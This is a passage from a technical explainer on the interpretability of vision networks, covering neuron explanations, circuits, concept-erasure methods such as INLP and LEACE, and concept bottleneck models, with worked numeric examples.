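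Those figures come from La Rosa and Gilpin's *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), whose method also removes the need for hand-labelled pictures. The user lists concepts, and a segmentation model marks where each one appears. Someone studying ambulances could add "red cross" and "flashing light" without outlining either in thousands of photographs.

On the scene network, the model's masks gave an average IoU of 0.079 in the highest range, compared with 0.070 for human masks. The benefit was greater for a network that recognises bird species, for which the researchers had no suitable human masks. Formulas based on human masks from a collection of scenes reached 0.052 and included "pool table", while the new method reached 0.077. In a study, 100 people rated the relevance of the new method's formulas to bird recognition at 4.30 out of 5 on average, compared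 with 1.51 for the scene-based formulas. A segmentation program with a fixed vocabulary scored higher than the new method on whether its concepts appeared in the active regions (3.83 against 3.32), probably because it gave safe answers such as "bird".

The name given to a unit still depends on whether people or a model labelled the images. For the scene images, formulas from human masks and model masks shared 86% of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. One unit matched "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's. Such differences matter little for media players, but someone testing the ambulance rule needs to know whether a unit matches "cross" or just "emblem".

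### An igloo in the corridor

A formula is more convincing if it predicts what happens on new pictures. Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas by editing photographs. Each unit in the layer they studied has a weight for each class, so they could pick a unit that contributed strongly to a class and add or remove what its formula described.

One unit that counted towards "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit, for water that isn't blue, counted towards "swimming hole". Making the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

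These edits show that the formulas can lead to correct predictions, which a high IoU alone does not show. But they are selected examples, with no count of failed attempts, and the pasted object had to be large enough. An edit also affects other units. The blue water fooled several networks, including ones that Mu and Andreas had not searched for formulas, so its effect may come more from the photographs that all of them were trained on than from one unit. The igloo fooled only the network in which they had found the unit, so it is better evidence for the formula. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

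### Windows above, wheels below

The formulas describe what a unit responds to, but to see how earlier units produce that response, one has to look at the weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They use "circuit" to mean a group of units and the weights connecting them.

The best-known example is a car detector in a middle-to-late layer called mixed4c. It receives input from units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. In a convolutional network, the weights between two units form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the earlier unit is active at a position, a positive weight there raises the later unit's activation and a negative weight lowers it. The grids for the car detector favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Its response therefore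 depends on how the parts are arranged, which neither a list of parts nor a formula over pixels can capture.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a network builds a category from parts that people can name. But positive weights from windows and wheels don't establish that the unit requires both. Each unit also adds a constant, the bias, to its weighted sum, and then ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Take an invented car unit with a weight of 1 for windows above and 1 for wheels below:

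| Windows above | Wheels below | Output with bias 0 | Output with bias −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 1 |

With a bias of 0, the unit adds up the evidence, and the AND-interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A bias of −1 makes the unit compute a conjunction, and the interaction is 1. The weights are the same in both cases, so the weights alone can't show which kind of unit the car detector is. Finding out requires either its bias and the usual sizes of its inputs, or its responses to pictures of wheels without windows and windows without wheels.

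Another circuit in InceptionV1 resembles a rule in DNF. Over several layers, one set of units detects dog heads facing left, a mirrored set detects heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues because the network could have just detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

They give their most thorough evidence for a simpler feature, curves. They generated images that maximise each curve detector's response, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until the detector for the next angle responded instead. They also set weights by hand based on their understanding of the circuit, and the detectors this produced behaved much like the originals. For the car detector, the argument rests on reading the weights. A similar reconstruction would be strong evidence, but it would take far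 more work. Olah and colleagues point out that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

### Cars among the dog detectors

In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads the car detector's information over several units that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them.

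Superposition makes a category hard to follow from layer to layer. Another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A researcher who examined only single units might conclude that the network loses its car detector after mixed4c, even though the information has only moved to a concept direction that spans many units.

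Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) notes that such units had limited early work on circuits in the later layers. It describes a way to trace circuits by removing one of the autoencoder's directions and finding which direction in the next layer changes most. The result depends on which part of a layer the autoencoder is trained on. InceptionV1 divides its layers into parallel branches, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained autoencoders on single branches, on the assumption that each feature would stay within one. The same researchers later found that features spread across branches much more than they had expected.

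### Circuits found and tested automatically

Olah and colleagues chose their examples by hand from one network and described their evidence for similar circuits in other networks as "anecdotal". Newer methods search for circuits automatically and test them by intervention.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from units that respond unusually strongly to a picture. They set one of these units to zero and measure how much the response of each unit in the next layer falls. They link two units if the fall is large and the units also tend to respond to the same pictures, then repeat the procedure from the linked units. For tanks, minibuses and moving vans, they found a shared circuit that they interpret as "wheel".

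Setting all the units in the circuits to zero lowered the class score by an average of 8.60 across four convolutional networks. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by 2.35, and removing units from outside the circuits lowered it by 1.74. So the circuits contain units that matter for the prediction. Part of the effect could still come from the zeros themselves, because zeroing a component can push a model far outside its normal range of activations (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

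But the links don't show how the units combine. In the invented car unit, removing either the windows or the wheels lowers the output by 1, whether the unit adds its inputs (from 2 to 1) or computes their conjunction (from 1 to 0). Only removing both distinguishes the two cases, because the output then falls by 2 for the sum and by 1 for the conjunction. If a unit computes "or" and both inputs are present, as with the van that has both a cross and a star, removing either one changes nothing, so neither link appears. The method also ignores cases in which removing one unit raises another's output, so it can't find "not". Kwon and colleagues removed one unit at a time because there are too many combinations to test.

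Vision transformers need a different approach. *CoSy* (2024) describes the formula method as mainly applicable to convolutional units. In transformers, information can move between patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this by adding patches back to a picture and measuring how far a feature's activation recovered. Choosing patches by their estimated influence on the feature restored the activation much better than choosing the patches where the feature was active. Naming a feature by what overlaps its active region can therefore give it the wrong name.

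Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, study the connections between a transformer's larger components instead. They compare a picture with a copy in which a program has replaced the object with background. For each connection, they replace the original signal with the one from the copy and check whether the class score drops. If it hardly changes, they leave that connection out of the circuit.

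Fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to keep accuracy nearly perfect for ImageNet classes. But the test for each class used only pictures of that class, so a circuit that gave the same answer for every picture would also pass. Better evidence comes from an experiment on CLIP, which can name a word written on a picture instead of the object in it. When the researchers suppressed the signal for the written word in the relevant circuit, the success rate of large-text attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

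Two searches for a circuit for the same class, using different pictures, found circuits that overlapped by 0.6 to 0.8, on the same measure used for regions. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. If they are right, finding one circuit for "ambulance" would not rule out others. The connections are also unlabeled, so the circuit could carry information about crosses, paintwork or whole vans.

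In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) name the steps by which CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons for abstract ideas, such as a face and a flame for "angry". They replaced part of each layer with a sparse approximation, much like a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features contributed to the answer. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and the share for objects and abstract ideas grew in later layers. Adding noise to the paths in CLIP that carried half of the traced contribution cut the probability of the correct answer to about a seventh. The same noise on random paths had almost no effect.

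This is good evidence that the paths matter, but weaker evidence that their features are named correctly. Ding and colleagues named features by correlating their activity with labels from a language model, then removed any label for something absent from the picture. In their example, a feature that responds to both red and circles is named "red" whenever the picture has no circle. A polysemantic feature can therefore make a path look like a simple step from a colour to an object. The tracing also treats contributions as approximately additive, so paths from "flame" and "face" to "angry" would look similar whether the network needs both or either one is enough.

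## Removing a concept and seeing whether the class goes with it

If a network needs both "flame" and "face" to classify an image as "angry", it should stop doing so when either concept is removed from its activations. Lovering and Pavlick ran this kind of test on their 18 classes of figures, each defined as a conjunction of concepts. If a classifier still recognises a class after one of its concepts is removed, that result needs an explanation.

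### Fodor's conditions as four tests

The tests are based on a 1998 book about what concepts have to be by Jerry Fodor, the critic of prototypes. He held that concepts act as mental causes and effects, that they apply to things in the world, that they are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, that people learn many of them, and that two people can have the same one. Because Fodor also accepted that a neural network could implement a symbolic system, Lovering and Pavlick test what a network does, not how it stores information.

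| Test | Fodor's condition | What the researcher does | What a symbolic system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | concepts apply to the world, and people share them | changes one concept in the picture and checks the label | change the label whenever the definition requires it |
| Type | concepts are constituents | trains a probe for a concept on some classes and tries it on others | use the same symbol in every class, so the probe still works |
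| Modularity | concepts are constituents | removes one concept from the activation and probes for all of them | lose that concept and keep the others |
| Causality | concepts are causes | removes one concept from the activation and predicts the class | guess the removed concept and get the others right |

They leave out learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn. Their classes are also plain conjunctions, so the tests don't cover thoughts in which the order of the parts matters, such as "John loves Mary".

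A program could name pictures by recording three symbols for each one and looking up the matching name. For "dax", the symbols are "horizontal", "oval" and "clean". Erasing the layout symbol, "horizontal", leaves "oval" and "clean", which match "dax", "surp" and "slup" equally well because the three differ only in layout. If the program then picks one of these names at random, it should be right a third of the time.

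Lovering and Pavlick tested five networks. They used a ResNet trained on ImageNet and two image networks from CLIP without modifying them. They trained the other two, a ResNet and a small convolutional network, from scratch on the 18 classes, with 1,000 pictures of each. The class predictor and the concept probes are all linear and take the same output activation as input.

### Three tests that the networks mostly passed

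For the grounding test, the researchers chose 1,000 sets of sizes and positions and drew each set in all 18 combinations of concepts. The networks labelled about 98% of these pictures correctly.

In a harder version, each class had its own colour in most or all of the training pictures, and the networks were tested on figures whose colour no longer indicated the class. When colour matched the class in 99% of the training pictures, the pretrained networks were still about 75% accurate, against 5.6% for guessing. Even when the match was perfect, they classified by shape rather than colour about half the time. Scimeca and colleagues' networks, by contrast, overwhelmingly used colour when it always matched shape. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that pretraining makes networks favour shape. They also point out that such mistakes don't show that a network lacks symbols, since a program with explicit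 symbols could learn the same misleading association with colour.

The type test checks whether "horizontal" is the same thing in an oval figure as in a rectangular one. The researchers trained a layout probe on just "dax", "surp" and "slup", then tested it on classes with other shapes or edges. Probes trained on one such set of classes were more than 99% accurate on those classes and about 75% on the rest. Probes trained on all the classes except one set did better. More variety should help, because a probe trained on "horizontal" only in clean ovals can learn something specific to clean ovals.

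The networks were also fairly modular. After the researchers removed a concept, probe accuracy for that concept usually fell to about chance or below, while accuracy for the other concepts mostly stayed above 75%. The separation was less clean when the removal method was fitted on only one set of classes, and removing layout then sometimes damaged shape information too.

Low accuracy alone doesn't show that the layout information is gone. For CLIP's vision transformer, accuracy on layout sometimes fell far below the 33% expected from guessing, and a probe that is wrong more often than guessing would be must still be responding to layout.

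### The class survives

All five networks failed the causality test. After the researchers removed layout, the class predictor should have been right about layout a third of the time, but it was right far more often. The same happened with shape and edge. The results held whether the removal method was trained on one set of classes or nearly all of them, and whether the test used familiar classes or new ones.

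The probe could no longer detect the concept, but the class predictor still behaved as if the concept were present. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the predictor relies on a different part of the activation than the probe does. How this can happen depends on the removal method.

They used Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced. It starts by training a linear probe with weights w to detect the concept. It then subtracts from each activation x the part that lies along w:

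x′ = x − [(x · w) / (w · w)] w.

The old probe now gives the same output for every picture. INLP trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

Here is an invented example with four pictures, whose activations have two numbers, a and b:

| Picture | Activation (a, b) | After removing a | Value of 2a − b |
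|---|---|---|---|
| oval 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| oval 2 | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | −2 |
| rectangle 1 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | −2 |
| rectangle 2 | (−1, −4) | (0, −4) | 2 |

The probe that separates the shapes by the widest margin uses only the first number, which is 1 for ovals and −1 for rectangles. INLP sets this number to zero. The second number, b, still contains information about shape, and the rule "oval if b is above −1" gets three of the four pictures right. A class predictor that used only b would give the same outputs as before.

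A second round removes b as well, leaving (0, 0) for every picture. This erases the shape along with everything else the two numbers encoded.

Lovering and Pavlick's results look very similar. They report the test after a single round, which removes the most prominent direction for the concept. When they ran more rounds, accuracy fell for all the concepts, including the ones they wanted to keep.

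Removing a concept usually takes more than one round. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word representations. This lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network could still predict it with 85.0% accuracy.

### Removing the difference between the averages

In the example, one well-chosen projection is enough to remove shape. The average oval is (1, 2) and the average rectangle is (−1, −2), so they differ along the direction (1, 2). Removing that direction leaves only the quantity 2a − b, shown in the last column. Its values are 2 and −2 for both ovals and rectangles, so nothing can now tell the shapes apart. One of the two dimensions is still available for other concepts.

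*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed this method, called mean projection. Mean projection removed gender information about as well in one step as INLP did in many. Once INLP had removed the gender information a linear classifier could detect, further rounds had much the same effect as random projections.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient for linear removal. A linear probe's average score for ovals is its score for the average oval. If the average oval and the average rectangle are identical, the probe's average scores are too, and no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, including the usual ones for training classifiers. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear probe can do better than a constant guess.

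Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. INLP and LEACE were both used to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, but a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Removal affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so someone using INLP would have attributed the concept's greatest influence to the wrong layer.

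A control experiment can reveal this kind of collateral damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed grammatical information from BERT and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

| What they removed | Word prediction after INLP | After as many random directions | Word prediction after LEACE | After as many random directions |
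|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.1% | – | 94.1% | – |
| grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Random removal did even more harm than INLP in two of the three cases, so INLP's apparently huge effect may not be specific to the information it removes. LEACE has a smaller effect, but it is clearly specific. As a further check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct grammatical labels back to the model. Performance recovered more fully after LEACE or mean projection than after INLP, which suggests that INLP had destroyed other information too.

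### When crosses and ambulances go together

Lovering and Pavlick's figures include every combination of concepts equally often. In photographs of ambulances, some combinations are more common than others, which can make a network appear to use a concept that it ignores.

Part of the problem is that a probe for a concept can also use features correlated with it. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen even when the concept alone would make the probe 100% accurate, because using the correlated features separates the groups by a wider margin. Removing the direction that such a probe finds for crosses would therefore also damage information about ambulances. In their experiments, INLP removed more of the information needed for the main task as the correlation grew, until the classifier's accuracy fell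 to chance.

LEACE does not train a probe, but it can produce the same false result. Suppose half the vehicles in a collection have a cross, and 80% of those are ambulances, compared with 20% of the vehicles without one. In each activation, the first number is 1 for ambulances and 0 for vans, and the second is 1 if there is a cross and 0 if not. The ambulance score is the first number, so the network doesn't use the cross.

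The average score is 0.8 for vehicles with a cross and 0.2 for the rest. LEACE has to make these averages equal. It lowers the first number by 0.3 for vehicles with a cross and raises it by 0.3 for the others:

| Vehicle | Ambulance score before | Ambulance score after |
|---|---|---|
| ambulance with a cross | 1 | 0.7 |
| ambulance without a cross | 1 | 1.3 |
| van with a cross | 0 | −0.3 |
| van without a cross | 0 | 0.3 |

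The edit lowers the scores of ambulances with a cross by 30%, although the cross had no influence on the score before the edit. The ambulance score now also reveals the cross, since an ambulance with a score of 0.7 must have one.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a concept and a class are correlated, removing all linear information about the concept across the whole collection either destroys the linear information about the class or leaves the concept readable within at least one class. They found concept information remaining within classes in all four vision networks they tested on 85 pairs of face attributes.

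Some newer methods have the same problem. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE, which removes a concept in the same sense as LEACE while preserving the activation's covariance with the class. SPLINCE must leave the concept readable within a class whenever the concept and the class are correlated, as He and colleagues show. Their own variant of LEACE removes only the differences within each class. In the example, it would delete the number for the cross and leave the ambulance score unchanged. Fitting ordinary LEACE on equal numbers of all four kinds of vehicle would do the same, which is another reason to collect vans with crosses.

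These problems can make an unused concept look important. Lovering and Pavlick had the opposite result, so correlation is unlikely to explain it.

### A feature for each combination

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "horizontal", "oval" and "horizontal oval" separately, and that the class predictor might use only "horizontal oval". Removing "horizontal" would then leave the class prediction intact.

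Such a representation could survive even complete linear removal. Suppose the activation has one number for shape and one for the combination:

| Figure | Shape | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| horizontal oval | 1 | 1 |
| vertical oval | 1 | −1 |
| horizontal rectangle | −1 | −1 |
| vertical rectangle | −1 | 1 |

The horizontal and vertical figures both average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing when asked to erase layout. But the four figures lie at the corners of a square, so a linear classifier with four classes can identify each one correctly. Layout can be read once the shape is known, but no single direction encodes it for both shapes.

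This can't be the whole explanation of the failed test. In some runs, the researchers trained the removal method only on "dax", "surp" and "slup", which are all clean ovals. Within that set, layout doesn't depend on any other concept, so a complete linear removal should have left the three classes hard to tell apart. The class predictor is also linear, yet it still got their layout right far more often than chance, so the removal was incomplete by Ravfogel and colleagues' definition.

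It is also unclear why the three pretrained networks would have features for these classes, which they had never seen. They might have general features for combinations like "horizontal oval", but leftover information about layout is a simpler explanation, which Lovering and Pavlick allow for.

### Composition in earlier layers

Alternatively, the network may represent "oval" and "horizontal" in its early layers, then combine them into a feature for the class. Removing "oval" from the output would then come too late, because the network would already have used it.

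Lovering and Pavlick trained probes for layout, shape and edge at each layer, and combined the three predictions into a class. They compared the accuracy of this composed probe with that of a classifier trained to predict the class directly from the same layer.

Suppose that at some layer the layout probe is 90% accurate, the shape probe 90% and the edge probe 95%. If their mistakes are independent, the composed probe is right in

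0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

of cases. If the mistakes fall on the same pictures as far as possible, the figure rises to 0.90. If they never coincide, it falls to 0.75.

On average, the results fitted the hypothesis. Classes became readable only after their component concepts did. For most networks, the direct classifier was about as accurate as the composed probe, though often slightly better. Early layers also confused fuzzy ovals with fuzzy polygons, as people do.

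But a network that never combines concepts could still produce most of this pattern. A correct class prediction also gives the correct layout, shape and edge, so we should expect the concepts to be at least as readable as the class. And a linear classifier can identify the class by adding the concept scores, so a direct classifier should be able to match the composed probe at any layer.

Comparing the composed probe and the direct classifier picture by picture is a stricter test than comparing their average accuracy, because they can have the same average and make different mistakes. If each is right on 77 of 100 pictures, they may be wrong about the same 23. But if their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on only about 59 (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.59), and only one is right on about 36.

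Lovering and Pavlick measured how strongly the concept predictions and class predictions were related, using normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1. If mistakes about the class come from mistakes about its concepts, a figure that the probes mistake for a rectangle should also be assigned to a rectangular class, so the measure should be high even at layers where accuracy is low. In most of the networks, it stayed low until the last layer, though CLIP's vision transformer may be an exception.

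This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. If a layer can't distinguish ovals from rectangles, both classifiers have to guess, and two independent guesses between two shapes agree only half the time. Lovering and Pavlick call the result inconclusive. Even perfect agreement would show only what can be decoded from a layer, because the researchers trained both classifiers themselves.

### Intervening before the output

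Later experiments on vision networks change the activations in earlier layers, and one comes close to overturning the negative result. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini, Pavlick and colleagues (2024) trained vision transformers to classify two objects as the same or different. The objects came in 16 shapes and 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if they matched in both, so the correct answer is itself a conjunction.

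Researchers looked for one set of directions that represents shape and another that represents colour. They then took the shape part of an object's activation in one picture and inserted it into an object's activation in another. If two objects differ only in shape, giving one the other's shape should change the model's answer from "different" to "same". In the early layers of a CLIP transformer, this worked for both shape and colour, and changing one didn't disturb the other. Around layer 6, the network moved from processing each object separately to comparing them.

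This is good evidence that a network can represent nameable concepts separately and use them to compute a conjunction, but it does not show that networks build object categories this way. The researchers trained the network specifically to compare two objects. They also found the directions by searching for ones that made the swaps succeed, a method that critics consider too flexible when misused. As a further check, they gave both objects the same invented colour, made by adding the representations of real colours. The network usually answered "same", but not when the invented colour was a random list of numbers.

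The right layer for an intervention also depends on where the information has moved. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare a picture with a copy that lacks some cue, such as the water behind a bird. At one layer after another, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy and measure how much of the cue's effect this undoes:

share undone = (score with cue − score after replacement) / (score with cue − score without cue).

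If the score is 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, the replacement undoes (10 − 7) / (10 − 6) = 75% of the cue's effect. In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, replacement typically stopped working between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, the cue's influence had spread to other locations.

For an ambulance, one could replace the activations at the cross's location with those from the same picture without a cross. This avoids both the probe and the artificial zeros of some other methods, but it needs a good minimal pair. Wang and Lu's result means that a failed replacement in a late layer is weak evidence that a network ignores a concept. It doesn't prove that Lovering and Pavlick intervened too late, because they edited the whole output activation and not one location.

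Probes can be a poor guide to which layer to intervene on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count simple shapes and copied activations between pictures with different counts. In the middle layers, copying the activation of a single object could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes could barely decode the count from it. In the last layers, probes could decode the count from the objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations had no effect. Probes could also decode the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying that token's activation changed the answer only near the end.

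The same can be true of directions within a layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied how a vision-language model distinguishes two kinds of text task. The direction with the strongest effect on the model's behaviour identified the task with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. INLP would probably not remove such a direction first, because it starts with the direction most useful to a probe.

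*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes that the model counts with the number features its probes detect. In one experiment, the researchers masked the patches that contained one to five black stones, to see whether the count fell by the same number. Masking a patch removes all of the model's information about that stone, including anything the probes missed, so the experiment is better evidence that the model counts from those patches than that it uses the particular features the probes found.

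None of these experiments repeats the causality test on the 18 classes with a better removal method. *LEACE* describes one that would suit the test, called concept scrubbing. It removes linear information about a concept from each layer in turn, passing the edited activations on to the next layer. If the class predictor could still tell "dax" from the rectangular "blick" after shape was scrubbed, leftover linear information would no longer be a good explanation. The network would have to encode shape in some other form, such as a feature for each combination.

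## Building a classifier that must go through the concepts

Removing a concept from a trained network is hard partly because the information may be stored in several places. A concept bottleneck model avoids having to find those places by predicting named concepts from the image, then predicting the class from those predictions alone.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

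class prediction = f(g(x)),

where g turns the picture x into one score per concept, and f turns those scores into a class. For ambulances, g might score "van", "cross" and "star", and f would have to decide from those three numbers. To make such a model from an ordinary network, they resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train these units on concept labels.

They compared several ways of training the two parts on the bird photographs of CUB-200, with 112 attributes as concepts:

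| Training | Errors on species | Errors on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| f learns from the true concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| f learns from g's predictions | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| f and g learn together | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| ordinary network, with probes for the concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Part of internal composition now holds by construction, because the class can depend only on the concept scores. This doesn't settle whether the scores measure the concepts they are named after, or how g computes them. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. g could then recognise an albatross as a whole and output the concept labels for its species. The scores would be accurate, but the network would be deriving the concepts from the class.

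A user can also correct a concept in the model and see whether the class changes. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in a severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a model that gave little weight to the concept labels during training, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse, because its f had learned to use numbers that no longer matched the concepts well.

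### Fitting a bottleneck to a frozen network

Training a bottleneck model from scratch requires concept labels for the training pictures. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead replace only the last step of a trained network. They use a linear probe to find a direction v for each concept, with as few as 50 pairs of pictures from another collection, such as Broden. The concept's score for an activation a is then (a · v) / (v · v), and a new linear layer learns to predict the class from these scores. If no labelled pictures of the concept exist, CLIP's embedding of its name can serve as the direction.

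They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| original | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| concepts from labelled pictures | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| concepts from CLIP's text embeddings | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| CLIP concepts plus a direct connection | 87.4% | 69.1% |

The direct connection in the last row adds a prediction made from the whole activation to the one made from the concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that such a connection makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the connection mostly changes answers that were wrong. The concepts don't explain the final answer for the pictures where the connection changes it.

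Other versions label the target pictures automatically. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3 for the important features of each class and the things usually seen around it, then removed any concept too similar to a class name. It trained each concept unit to follow CLIP's similarity between the pictures and the concept's name. With 4,505 concepts, its ImageNet model was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

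Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out in *VLG-CBM* that some of those concepts, such as "loud music", are not visible. They label a concept as present only if Grounding DINO, a program that draws boxes around things named in text, detects it with enough confidence.

Another approach is to take the concepts from the network and name them afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and names each direction after the closest of 20,000 common English words. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to suggest names, then rebuilds each picture's embedding from a few of the named concepts. Across 11 datasets, a linear layer averaged 87.0% accuracy on the rebuilt embeddings and 87.4% on the originals.

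### Logic gates instead of a weighted sum

Most of these models end with a weighted sum, which can't express rules such as "a red cross or a blue star, but not a red star or a blue cross". *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the weighted sum. One gate could respond to "red and cross" and another to "blue and star".

Each gate takes two concept scores between 0 and 1. To make the gates trainable, the researchers use smooth formulas that agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1. "Exactly one of a and b", known as XOR, becomes

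a + b − 2ab,

which is 1 if only one score is 1, and 0 if both or neither are. Each unit has a set of weights g₁ to g₁₆, which add up to 1, for the 16 possible gates on two inputs. Its output is the largest of the weighted gate outputs:

output = max [gᵢ × gateᵢ(a, b)].

A unit can therefore remain a mix of gates. Suppose it gives "and" a weight of 0.6 and "or" a weight of 0.4. It outputs 0.6 when both concepts are present and 0.4 when only one is. Calling it an "and" unit because that gate has the largest weight would leave out its response to a single concept.

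The gates improved accuracy on three standard collections, where AwA2 contains photographs of animals:

| Step from concepts to class | CUB-200 | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighted sum | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| small neural network | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
| 16 kinds of gate | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |
| 8 simpler kinds of gate | 63.3% | 86.4% | 59.5% |

On a collection of over 500 kinds of scene, gates and a weighted sum were about equally accurate, at 85%.

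Vemuri and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of gates matters, but the drop on birds, to well below the plain weighted sum, probably has as much to do with training or the number of units as with logic. The eight simpler kinds of gate include "and", "or", "not" and gates that pass one concept through unchanged, and in principle the final sum could build XOR from these as a + b − 2ab.

They also found that random pairs of concepts worked as well as learned pairs. Using random pairs reduces the computation needed for training, but it also makes a pair's appearance in a formula weak evidence that the two concepts belong together. One learned formula describes a grasshopper sparrow as having either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. That may help separate the sparrow from the other 199 species, but it is unlikely to define the species.

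The evidence is better when the true rule is known. The researchers generated scenes of simple solids from rules such as "exactly one of sphere and cone", and their models recovered the correct formulas and made no errors in two runs. So the method can find a rule when its gates can express it and the concepts are easy to detect, but gates on whole-picture concepts still don't solve binding.

### Recovering the activation from random concepts

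*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) explains why, when a bottleneck model's final layer is trained, the model's accuracy doesn't show that its concepts are enough to identify the class.

Suppose that a network's activations have three numbers, but the third is always the sum of the first two, so every activation has the form (s, t, s + t). The original ambulance score is 4s − t. Now choose two arbitrary lists of weights, (3, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and call their outputs "cross" and "light":

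"cross" = 3s + 2t − (s + t) = 2s + t

"light" = −s − t + 2(s + t) = s + t

Subtracting "light" from "cross" gives s, and subtracting s from "light" gives t. The original score is therefore 5 × "cross" − 6 × "light", whatever the picture:

| Activation | "Cross" | "Light" | Original score | 5 × "cross" − 6 × "light" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 25 − 18 = 7 |
| (1, 3, 4) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 25 − 24 = 1 |
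| (0, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 | −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

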